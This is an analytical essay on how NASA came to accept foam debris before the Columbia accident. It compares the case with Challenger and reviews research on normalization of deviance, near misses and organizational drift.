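In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the Shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 percent a year. The Board traced this partly to a feeling that the agency had overreacted to the Presidential Commission and added too many layers of safety inspection. Later cuts had more to do with the International Space Station. From 1994 the White House budget office made NASA cover the station's cost overruns from its human spaceflight budget, and the Shuttle was the only other large program in that budget. Over about a decade the Shuttle budget lost some 40 percent of its purchasing power, while NASA's budget as a whole lost 13 percent. The Shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

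An advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, reported in 1995 that the Shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system." It recommended less NASA oversight, a single main contractor and a smaller safety organization, "without reducing safety." NASA's safety advisory panel replied that this smacked of complacency, but NASA took the committee's advice. In 1996 it signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a company owned by two of its contractors, which took over much of the preparation and inspection of the Shuttle. The same year, NASA moved program management back to Johnson Space Center. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, objected that this restored the arrangement NASA had before the Challenger accident, and he resigned when he lost the argument.

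NASA cut its safety staff, assuming that contractors would take over more of the work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one person holding at least three safety positions, and it was surprised at how long NASA took to produce basic trend data. In March 2000, an independent team had warned NASA about the tendency to accept a risk "solely because of prior success."

It is harder to say which of these losses mattered for Columbia. A 1994 review judged the first cuts to be mostly gains in efficiency, and the Board found no evidence that merging the contracts had by itself added technical risk. NASA had also moved program management back to headquarters in 2002, so that reform was formally in place again when Columbia launched. The most direct link is that NASA had cut its camera teams, and on Columbia's last launch none of its tracking cameras got a clear view of where the foam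 hit the wing.

### A requirement the Shuttle never met

The propellants in the external tank were hundreds of degrees below zero. Without insulation, ice would have formed on the outside and could have broken off during launch, so workers sprayed an inch or two of foam over most of the tank. They shaped thicker pieces by hand over some fittings. Two of these pieces, the bipod ramps, covered the attachments that held the front of the orbiter to the tank.

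NASA's written specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank except material that launch heating would normally wear away. Because designers expected only tiny impacts, they required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds of energy. The shield consisted mostly of fragile tiles, with panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a carbon composite, along the front edges of the wings.

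Columbia returned from the first Shuttle flight, in April 1981, with so much debris damage that crews had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing it for launch if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. Most early flights had met the rule for the O-rings, but the Board found that no mission had ever met the debris requirements. Foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles.

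Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp. The table gives the seven known losses.

| Flight | Foam lost from the left ramp | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after workers made vent holes in nearby foam |
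| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies, closed with different reasons |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action," due after the next launch |
| STS-107, January 2003 | Roughly 20 by 10 by 6 inches | In-Flight Anomaly |

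Only 72 missions had images good enough to show the left ramp, so the known rate was about one flight in ten.

### From anomaly to maintenance

Before the next launch, a named part of NASA had to resolve any problem formally designated an In-Flight Anomaly or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. After STS-7, managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the orbiter. The paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam loss that had caused the damage. Engineers tried to fix the foam after later flights but never fully understood why it came off.

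In December 1988, two months after flights resumed, debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis on STS-27R. The crew inspected the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm, and the commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later said the vehicle looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. Atlantis landed with 707 dents and one tile missing. The exposed spot was over a thick aluminum plate, and Gibson believed that without the plate the heat might have burned through. Although the debris was not foam, the flight showed that launch debris could come close to destroying an orbiter. NASA switched to a better material for the nose cap, and the investigating team recommended design changes to eliminate sources of debris generally.

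NASA came to describe foam damage as a "turnaround issue," meaning work for the maintenance crews between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board dated the first use of this label to 1990. In 1992, for the first time, NASA launched a mission before closing the foam anomaly from the previous one. By 1993 managers were closing anomalies partly on the grounds that the damage was "in-family," meaning within past experience.

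NASA had introduced the term "in-family" after Challenger, so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would get more attention. An in-family problem was one that engineers had previously experienced, analyzed and understood. The program could also approve performance outside the specified limits as in-family. The reform gave the old experience base an official name, and any problem reclassified as in-family automatically got less attention. Engineers had clearly experienced foam loss before, but nobody had shown that they understood it.

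The response to STS-87 shows how this worked when NASA took a problem seriously. The shuttle returned from that flight in November 1997 with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch, after a change in the chemicals used to make the foam. Managers classified the damage as out-of-family, and engineers tried corrections over nine missions. They then closed the anomaly because foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level," which, according to the Board, was simply the level NASA had been used to before.

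Managers also used "accepted risk" and "no safety-of-flight issue" interchangeably. An accepted risk, much like the "acceptable risk" of the Challenger years, was still a danger, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no threat to the crew or vehicle. After STS-50, which had the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history, one office closed the anomaly as an accepted risk and another closed it as no safety-of-flight issue. Either label allowed the next launch, so the two offices did not have to settle which was correct.

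### STS-112 and the missing anomaly

On 7 October 2002 a piece of the left bipod ramp came off Atlantis and tore the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. The Shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, chaired the meeting that decided against it. The tank project was told to find the cause by 5 December, although the next flight, STS-113, was to launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after STS-107, Columbia's last flight.

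At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113, the tank project argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage, that experienced workers had made the ramp and that another loss was no more likely than before. It also stated, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. Even if every statement had been correct, an unchanged chance of losing foam was no reason to think the next piece would be harmless. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It had left out three earlier losses and counted the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, as being as likely to fail as the left. The four losses that NASA knew about had occurred on nearly 6 percent of the flights with usable images.

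O'Connor, who had returned to NASA as head of safety, questioned the reasoning. The participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue," and STS-113 flew. It launched at night, so nobody knows whether it also lost foam. The documents for the STS-107 review did not discuss the STS-112 loss, because program rules required this only for anomalies and the loss had been classified as an action. The O-ring constraint had similarly dropped out of Challenger's last review after a clerical change in the problem's status.

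The schedule gave managers a reason to prefer the weaker label. NASA had promised the White House that it would launch Node 2, the module that would complete the American core of the space station, by 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew before they exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but workers told the Board that there was some. The Board believed the workers, but concluded only that the deadline may have begun to influence decisions.

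This caution seems right, because NASA had grounded the whole fleet that summer over technical problems found during maintenance, even though it faced the same deadline. So managers were still willing to lose weeks over a defect they considered dangerous. But those delays used up the remaining slack in the schedule, and the first loss of bipod foam that NASA did not classify as an anomaly came right afterward.

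### Sixteen days in January

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later a piece of the left bipod ramp struck its left wing. Photo analysts found the strike the next day. They had never seen so large a piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb. By the Board's figures for its size and density, the block weighed about 1.7 pounds, and its speed relative to the wing was roughly 700 feet per second. Its energy was therefore about

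½ × (1.67 / 32.2) × 700² ≈ 12,700 foot-pounds.

The block struck at a shallow angle, which the first analysts estimated at less than 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, its motion into the surface alone would have had roughly 250,000 times the energy that the heat shield was specified to withstand.

A United Space Alliance manager initially classified the strike as out-of-family. A group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, began to study it. By the afternoon of 17 January, before the team had done any analysis, other managers had agreed that the strike posed no safety problem and that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. In the mission's engineering log for 20 January, the debris was compared to the piece from STS-112, which had hit a booster and not a wing.

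### Using Crater outside its limits

Boeing estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that engineers normally used to judge whether small pieces of ice from the tank could harm the tiles. It gives the depth of a dent, p, as

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6)).

L and d are the projectile's length and diameter, and ρ_P is its density. V is the part of its velocity directed into the surface, and V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Tripling both the projectile's length and its diameter triples the predicted depth of the dent. Nobody had checked whether this held for anything like the piece that hit Columbia. The test pieces were at most 3 cubic inches, and the foam block was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large.

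The Crater equation predicted a dent deeper than the tile, which suggested that hot gas could reach the aluminum underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the first was based only on small pieces, so it gave little assurance about a large block.

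For the RCC panels, the team used a similar method calibrated with ice. It predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the team's 15 scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the engineers judged that the panel would survive and did not analyze the panels further. NASA had never tested the effect of bipod foam hitting a panel. In July 2003, during the investigation, engineers fired a foam block at a wing panel, roughly matching the size and speed of the foam in the actual strike, and it broke a hole roughly 16 inches across.

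The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing had just transferred this work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers in California.

### Three requests for a photograph

The team could have reduced much of this uncertainty by looking at the wing. Engineers and contractors made three separate requests for military images of Columbia in orbit.

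On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy, for outside help. On 21 January Bob White of United Space Alliance telephoned Lambert Austin, a manager at Johnson, with the same request. That day Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed his own department at Johnson to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. He mentioned that some old-timers remembered getting it in the early 1980s. His department was not the usual channel for such a request during a mission, and program managers later regarded the request as something the engineers wanted but did not need.

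Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, and on the morning of 22 January the military began planning for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They said no, and she had the request canceled within 90 minutes of Hale's call. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, whose members took the cancellation as an answer to their own request. They then heard that they would need to show a "mandatory need." When the Board asked what that meant, most of the team's members shrugged. They had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the photographs they needed to assess it. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar burden of proof in 1986.

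Ham also thought little could be done about any damage. If that had been true, a photograph would have been of little use to the crew, so the case against getting one depended heavily on this untested belief. The Board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might have saved the crew.

Managers knew something of the danger. Ham had attended the review for STS-113, and on 21 January she wrote to Dittemore that its reasoning "was lousy then and still is." The next day she asked Austin whether NASA could say that foam was too light to do dangerous damage. He replied "NO" and listed the RCC panels among the areas that worried him most. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, and the Board concluded that she was thinking mainly about whether the foam would delay it. She and others relied heavily on Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist who expected only minor damage but was not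 an expert on RCC.

The engineers did not openly contradict the managers' conclusion. On 24 January the team reported large uncertainties but no safety-of-flight issue. Don McCormack, who led the mission's engineering support, gave Ham's team a short verbal summary that mentioned the uncertainty, and Ham asked whether the damage was only a turnaround issue. The official minutes omitted the discussion. Rocha had written, but not sent, an e-mail calling the refusal of images "bordering on irresponsible." By 26 January he had accepted the analysis. At a meeting the next day every engineer present agreed that Columbia was safe to land, although most structural engineers at Johnson still wanted the images.

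Mission Control had already told the crew about the strike in case a reporter asked, and had assured them that there was "absolutely no concern for entry." Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February.

### The two accidents side by side

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Hot gas should not reach the O-rings | The tank should not shed dangerous debris |
| First known departure | Second flight | First flight |
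| Damage over time | More frequent from 1984, and it reached a secondary ring | Roughly constant |
| Last change of status | Problem listed as closed | "Action" instead of anomaly |
| Written alarm before the final flight | Memos from Boisjoly and others | None like them found |
| Final discussion | One evening, 34 people | Two weeks, e-mail across several centers |
| What engineers wanted | A warmer launch | Photographs of the wing |

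The O-ring and foam problems developed in similar ways, though not on the "identical trajectories" that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described. In both cases engineers treated the first violation as tolerable, each safe flight helped justify the next, and a late warning led to no urgent action. But O-ring damage became more frequent and took more dangerous forms, and the accepted limit rose to accommodate it. Foam loss stayed relatively constant over the Shuttle's life, according to the Board's own chapter on the foam decisions, while NASA's official response to it became weaker. Somebody watching only for worsening damage could easily have missed the drift in the foam case.

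NASA also treated tile damage as ordinary from the beginning. Before the Shuttle ever flew, it had budgeted money and time to replace tiles damaged during launch and reentry. In *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, Vaughan suggests that this early definition may explain why engineers did not write a series of increasingly worried memos about foam, as they had about the O-rings. Her suggestion is plausible, because a scorched O-ring was a failure that someone had to explain, while a dented tile was added to an existing repair list. This difference also makes the foam case the more worrying of the two, because an organization that relies on an engineer like Boisjoly to raise the alarm may get no warning.

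Outsiders had given NASA some warning. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000, and attributed roughly 40 percent of that risk to debris. NASA wrote two years later to praise the work, but the Board thought the agency had never made full use of it.

Information also spread much faster and further before the final decisions about Columbia, which complicates the lessons of 1986. The Presidential Commission believed that senior officials would have stopped Challenger's launch if they had known the facts. In Columbia's case, hundreds of people received the video of the strike, and both the program manager and the head of the management team knew about it within a day. They interpreted it in light of their earlier decision about STS-113, so telling more people did not change what they decided.

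### How much the Board's agreement proves

The Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam." It traced that culture to budget and policy decisions by NASA, Congress and the White House, and used Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" for the acceptance of foam loss. It also insisted that individuals were still responsible for their actions. The Board's endorsement is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory because, according to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, and the report gave social causes equal weight with technical ones partly at her urging.

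The e-mails, slides and transcripts are better evidence, because the people who produced them had no theory to defend and did not know what would happen. They support Vaughan on the main point, that people judged new damage by what they had accepted before. They fit her emphasis on rule-following less well. The Board found that NASA had not followed its own requirements on foam, and that the Mission Management Team met on only five days of the flight, although program rules required daily meetings. Managers demanded a formal requirement for photographs while being lax about the rules that applied to themselves.

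In another chapter of *NASA Cultures*, a historian of technology named Brown puts more weight on changes in engineering. Brown argues that Boeing's engineers did not know Crater's limits because it had become harder for users to see how computer models worked. That explains part of the faulty analysis, but the team did tell managers that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data, and the warning made little difference to people who already expected a harmless result.

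### New people or old pressures

After Challenger, NASA replaced the directors of Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy, and by 2003 many other people had left. This turnover could explain why NASA lost what it had learned. The Board saw that loss in the contrast between STS-27R, when Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage at once, and STS-107, when managers declined to look. Boeing's transfer of the Crater work is an even clearer case of experience not reaching the people who needed it.

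But people in the shuttle program still knew much of the relevant history. Rocha's colleagues remembered the earlier military photographs. Austin could recall debates about debris going back to the original requirement. Dittemore and Ham had both heard the argument for flying after STS-112 three months earlier. NASA had also frozen hiring for most of the 1990s, so it was losing more experienced people than it was gaining new ones who might accept the existing standard without question. NASA began accepting foam damage on the first flight, and that acceptance did not depend on new staff to continue.

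Before both accidents, NASA was short of money, had promised more flights than it could comfortably manage and was trying to prove its worth to Congress and the White House. The people had changed more than these pressures, which fits Vaughan's 1996 argument that new managers in the same position would make similar mistakes. Her argument is more impressive than an explanation after the fact because she published it seven years before the loss of Columbia, although she did not predict what would fail or when. Pressure alone cannot explain why NASA stopped flying for some defects and not for foam. The earlier decision to treat foam as a maintenance issue seems essential to explaining this, since it determined which problems could delay a flight at all.

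The budget cuts that led staff to leave NASA also increased the pressure on those who remained, so the effects of the departures and the pressure are almost impossible to separate. Two accidents at one agency are too few to determine how much each contributed.

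## How newcomers inherit a shifted standard: theories and experiments

Once a standard has shifted, newcomers may learn the shifted version from their colleagues. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in experiments without budgets or deadlines, where they replaced people on a schedule and observed which habits remained.

Suppose an engineer joins a program in its fifth year. The specification allows no damage to a certain seal, but charts from recent reviews show that her colleagues accept damage up to a certain depth. They know the hardware far better than she does, and it has flown safely with that damage many times. She would need a strong reason to reject their limit, so she takes it as normal. When a slightly deeper scar turns up, she compares it with the accepted limit and sees little difference. If she approves it, the next person to join will find the new limit in the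 charts.

A newcomer can inherit a shifted standard without being careless. She can look up the specification, but everyone around her regards it as out of date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers examined O-ring damage and foam strikes one incident at a time. People who work that way rarely have reason to work out how far the standard has moved in total.

Newcomers also learn from how their colleagues behave. Roberto (2007), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, recounts the organizational theorist Karl Weick's analysis of the Mann Gulch wildfire, which killed 13 firefighters. The crew expected a "ten o'clock fire," one they could contain by ten the next morning. Despite early signs of something worse, the foreman told them to eat dinner and later went to eat his own, and another man stopped to take photographs. The others concluded that the fire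 couldn't be very serious. Weick was describing a single fire, but a new engineer who sees that experienced colleagues aren't worried about a damaged seal may reason the same way.

### A ratchet in six rounds

A ratchet turns in one direction only. A simple model of drift works like one, with a limit that people update after every round:

new limit = the larger of (old limit, worst damage survived).

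In the invented example below, the numbers are percentages of a part's thickness, the written limit is zero, and an entirely new team takes over after round 3.

| Round | Team | Limit at the start | Worst damage survived | New limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | First | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | First | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | Second | 9 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | Second | 12 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
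| 6 | Second | 12 | 17 | 17 | 5 |

The limit rises by 17 points, although neither team ever accepts an increase of more than 5 at once. The first team takes it from 0 to 9 and the second from 9 to 17. In round 4, the damage is only 3 points over the second team's limit, but 12 points over the written limit.

Replacing the staff does not change the result, because the new team starts with the old team's limit. This ratchet adds to the broader reasons the Board had for warning that NASA could not solve its problems simply through retirements, resignations and transfers.

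Damage gets worse over the six rounds, but the limit would tend to rise even without such a trend. If damage varies at random around a constant level, the chance that any given round is the worst so far is 1 divided by the number of rounds. The expected number of increases in six rounds is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45.

The increases become rarer, but the limit never falls. A team can therefore drift even while its hardware behaves as it always has, which is roughly what happened with the foam.

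The ratchet model fits the Shuttle's nozzle joints fairly well. Their deepest erosion rose from 0.039 inches in February 1984 to 0.046 that August and 0.171 in April 1985. When a later flight came back with 0.075 inches, Mulloy reported it as within accepted experience, as the model would predict. The model fits the field joints badly. Their worst erosion before Challenger's last flight was 0.053 inches, in 1981, so under the model the accepted limit would have stayed there. But in 1984 reviewers accepted up to 0.090 inches, more than any field joint had experienced, because engineers had a calculation and a laboratory test to support it.

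The model leaves out arguments of that kind, along with repairs, budgets and people who object. It tracks only the depth of damage, so it does not capture damage that became more frequent or took a new form, such as gas blowing past a ring that had not sealed. It also does not include whether the part can withstand the damage. The teams in the table would make the same decisions whether the part could safely lose 30 percent of its thickness or would fail at 18 percent. In the first case they would have learned something true about the part, while in the second they would be one small step from an accident.

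### Norms that outlive the people who started them

In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion to study how people form standards when they have nothing to measure against. *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (Sherif, 1937) describes a session in which a woman called Miss X judged how far the light moved alongside Sherif's secret helper. When the helper's answers varied around twelve inches, hers did too. The helper then switched to three inches, suggesting aloud that Sherif had changed the distance, and Miss X gradually lowered her answers, though with some resistance. After the helper fell silent, Sherif told Miss X that she was underestimating, and her answers immediately grew. She seemed quite disturbed to learn afterward that the light had never moved.

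In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell tested whether such a standard could outlive the people who introduced it. They formed small groups made up mostly of confederates, who gave exaggerated estimates of the illusion, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, and later replaced the earliest participants too. The exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last confederate had left, so participants were passing on a standard that none of them had introduced.

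Popular accounts often leave out that the estimates kept shrinking with each replacement until they were back to normal. According to Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not keep an arbitrary tradition going against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction," and that a belief that lasted must have some value of its own. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from their work. Caldwell and Eve also describe a 1971 follow-up by Weick and Gilfillan, in which groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully over several generations but soon dropped a more complicated one.

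In the 1961 experiment, newcomers corrected the standard because each saw the light for themselves and moved the estimate back a little. An engineer who joined the Shuttle program had less evidence against the standard she inherited, because she mostly saw flights that landed safely, which seemed to support it.

Caldwell and Eve's own experiment bears on this difference because they varied how well people could judge the results of their choices. They recruited 100 people in Scotland and arranged them in 20 chains of five. Each person studied photographs of two earlier towers, then had seven minutes to build the tallest tower they could from raw spaghetti and modeling clay. The experimenters built the first two towers in every chain, using a square design in half the chains and a tripod in the other half. From the third person on, participants saw only towers by other participants. Each participant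 earned £1 plus 50 pence for every 10 centimeters of height.

In half the chains, the experimenters also told participants that each tower would go through five minutes of structural tests before anyone measured it, and that they would lose money if it collapsed. In fact, an experimenter just sat beside the tower for five minutes without touching it, so the two conditions differed only in what participants believed.

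People who expected the tests copied the towers they had been shown more closely, with an average similarity of 2.41 on a four-point scale of design features, against 1.77 in the other condition. In the chains with supposed tests, the third, fourth and fifth towers still resembled the original design more than chance would predict, while in the other chains the resemblance had disappeared by then. The experimenters left out two chains because participants at a science center did not seem to believe in the tests, but including those chains did not change which results were significant.

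This is the most relevant of the transmission experiments to the booster joint, because Thiokol's engineers also could not tell how well a judgment about a ring would hold up until after the next flight, and often not even then. But the experiment did not show that copying was harmful. Caldwell and Eve had expected uncertainty to prolong the use of the square design in particular, which was the worse of the two. They found no significant evidence of this, and no significant effect of uncertainty on the height of the towers.

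Accepted damage was also more institutionalized than an estimate called out in a dark room. Zucker (1987), in a review of theories about organizations, names two features of an institutionalized practice. People treat it as a rule-like fact that exists outside themselves, and it is part of a formal structure that does not depend on who is there. An erosion limit on a signed review chart has both features. Laboratory groups may therefore lose their norms much faster than an organization with files would.

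Details can also disappear as people pass on a standard. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) review relevant experiments in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. In these studies, one person reads some material and recalls it for the next, who recalls it for a third. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett did this in 1932 with Native American folk tales and English participants. The stories shrank to little more than the gist, and participants dropped or replaced supernatural events that made no sense to them. In later experiments, information passed along a chain tended to move toward what people already believed, including their stereotypes.

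The reasons for a limit are probably easier to lose than the limit itself. Within a year of accepting the 0.090-inch figure, NASA was applying the argument behind it to unsealed rings, which that argument had never covered. But largely the same people were involved, and they had the original charts, so imperfect memory can explain only part of this. Mesoudi and Whiten argue that small biases in transmission can help explain patterns across whole societies, but they call some of these links tentative.

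The participants in these experiments were mostly strangers who met for minutes. Unlike engineers, they had no specification to consult, no test budget and no customer, and their poor estimates put no lives at risk. Shuttle engineers also had years of training and could prove a colleague wrong with a measurement, which made them hard to persuade in other circumstances. The experiments make it plausible that a standard can outlast everyone who set it, but they can't show how often or how fast this happens among professionals.

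### Why a near miss reassures people

The ratchet works only if people treat damage they have survived as acceptable. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They defined a near miss as a failure averted partly by chance. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss similarly to the successful one, and only the manager who failed differently.

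In a second set of studies, participants made decisions for a space mission. In one experiment, everyone read the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Near-miss information led people to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley found that these people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. If engineers respond the same way, they may give a manager the same probability of failure as last year even though they have become much more comfortable with the risk.

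Later studies found the same effect in other settings. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, members of the public and professional risk analysts who had previously escaped a disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. For *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 241 people in and around Milan, 151 of whom lived in areas that the Seveso River floods. In late 2018 a severe storm flooded much of northern Italy, but the Seveso stayed within its banks. Some participants read about this escape and saw a photograph of the dry riverbed. They expected less risk and less damage from floods, and were less inclined to protect themselves, than participants who read only about the river's history. The effect persisted among people who had lived with repeated floods.

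Some participants in the Milan study may not have been making a mistake. When a river stays within its banks during an exceptional storm, that is some evidence that it can hold the water from such storms, and only one of the two groups received this evidence. The O-rings raise the same difficulty, because a damaged ring that held was some reason to think damaged rings could hold.

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, removed the ambiguity by telling people the exact odds. Their 160 participants faced a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost them 18 units of experimental money, and could trade insurance against it over 18 rounds. A near miss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one. Everyone knew the chance of a loss was always 1 in 18, so a near miss contained no information. Near misses had no significant effect on how much people valued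 insurance when they priced it privately, but in a market with other people, they made buyers offer about 0.26 units more. Buyers therefore became more cautious, the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley had found.

Heinrich and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used hypothetical scenarios, while theirs used real money. But each of their participants saw only about two near misses. The participants also knew the odds, which may matter more than the money. Nobody at NASA knew the odds of losing a Shuttle, so people had to infer the danger from events and could read a near miss as a sign of either danger or safety.

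Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterward, but thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened countered the effect. The pattern held in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Marshall's response to the damage on flight 51-B in 1985 went from alarm to reassurance within about a week.

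People who feel safer do not always take fewer precautions. The field study *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compared residents' answers before and after a fire that had threatened them. Afterward, they thought the risk was lower but planned to take more precautions against fire. In 1985, NASA similarly considered a joint safe enough to fly while a task force was redesigning it.

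### What 24 safe flights can show

A run of safe flights puts an upper limit on the risk, though a loose one. Suppose that every flight carries the same risk of disaster, p, and that the result of one does not affect another. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, statisticians often look for the value of p that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

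p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Safe flights in a row | Highest loss rate compatible with the record, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | About 53 percent |
| 24 | About 12 percent |
| 87 | About 3.4 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

Before Challenger's last launch, NASA could not have ruled out a loss rate of one in nine flights from the flight record alone. Even the 87 safe flights between the accidents were too few to rule out a rate of one in 30. By the time Columbia broke apart, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1.8 percent, which is well below both rates. NASA would have needed almost 300,000 flights without a loss to support its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record alone.

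Assuming that flights are alike makes the record look more informative than it was. Only four of the 23 flights with boosters available for inspection had joints at 63°F or below, and four safe flights don't rule out losing half of all launches in such weather. Drift also violates the assumption. If people accept a little more damage each year, the early flights were safer than the next one will be, so including them in the average understates the next flight's risk.

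Engineers would have learned more from counting seal damage than from counting lost shuttles, because most flights from 41-B onward had seal problems, while the crews of all 24 flights before the Challenger accident returned safely.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. It argued that a person who plays roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's people did not see their decisions that way as they made them. This is a good objection to the comparison as a description of anyone's state of mind, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone at NASA could have done in 1985 without hindsight.

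### Other theories of drift

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued before Vaughan that disasters develop slowly. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described an incubation period, often many years long, in which warning signs accumulate and people misread or ignore them. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, credits him with beginning the study of such failures and explains that, in his account, people miss the signs because of their beliefs about the world and their norms and rules for dealing with hazards. The weakness of Turner's idea is that it covers nearly every disaster that developed over time, because it requires only that warnings build up, not that the accepted standard shift.

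After Challenger, the organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken proposed that organizations *fine-tune* themselves. When things go well, managers conclude that they are spending too much on safety and keep trimming the margin until something breaks. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a similar process in everyday work. As managers push to cut costs and workers look for ways to save effort, practice migrates toward a safety boundary that nobody can see clearly until someone crosses it.

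Scott Snook studied how US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. He used the term *practical drift* for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Roberto explains that the case also did not fit Charles Perrow's division of organizations into loosely and tightly coupled, which depends on how quickly a change in one part affects the others. Snook concluded that the no-fly-zone operation had moved between the two classes. Its units usually worked fairly independently, so a local habit did little harm. On rare occasions they suddenly depended on each other, and then it was dangerous for one unit to assume that another was following written procedure.

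| Account | What moves | What moves it | Relation to the written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's incubation period | Unnoticed warning signs accumulate | Shared beliefs about hazards | The rules may help to hide the danger |
| Starbuck and Milliken's fine-tuning | Safety margins shrink | Confidence from success | Managers may change the rules on purpose |
| Rasmussen's migration | Daily work approaches the safety boundary | Pressure to save money and effort | People adapt their work around the rules |
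| Snook's practical drift | Local practice separates from procedure | Habits that suit local work | Practice leaves the rules |
| Vaughan's normalization of deviance | People accept more damage | Earlier acceptances used as precedents | Practice mostly stays within the rules |

Each of these theories fits part of the Shuttle's history. NASA cut its safety staff after declaring the vehicle operational, which is an example of fine-tuning. The booster manager who worried more about parachutes than joints was responding to cost, as Rasmussen would expect. Vaughan's account of precedent explains why NASA grounded its fleet for some defects but not for foam, a difference that pressure alone cannot explain.

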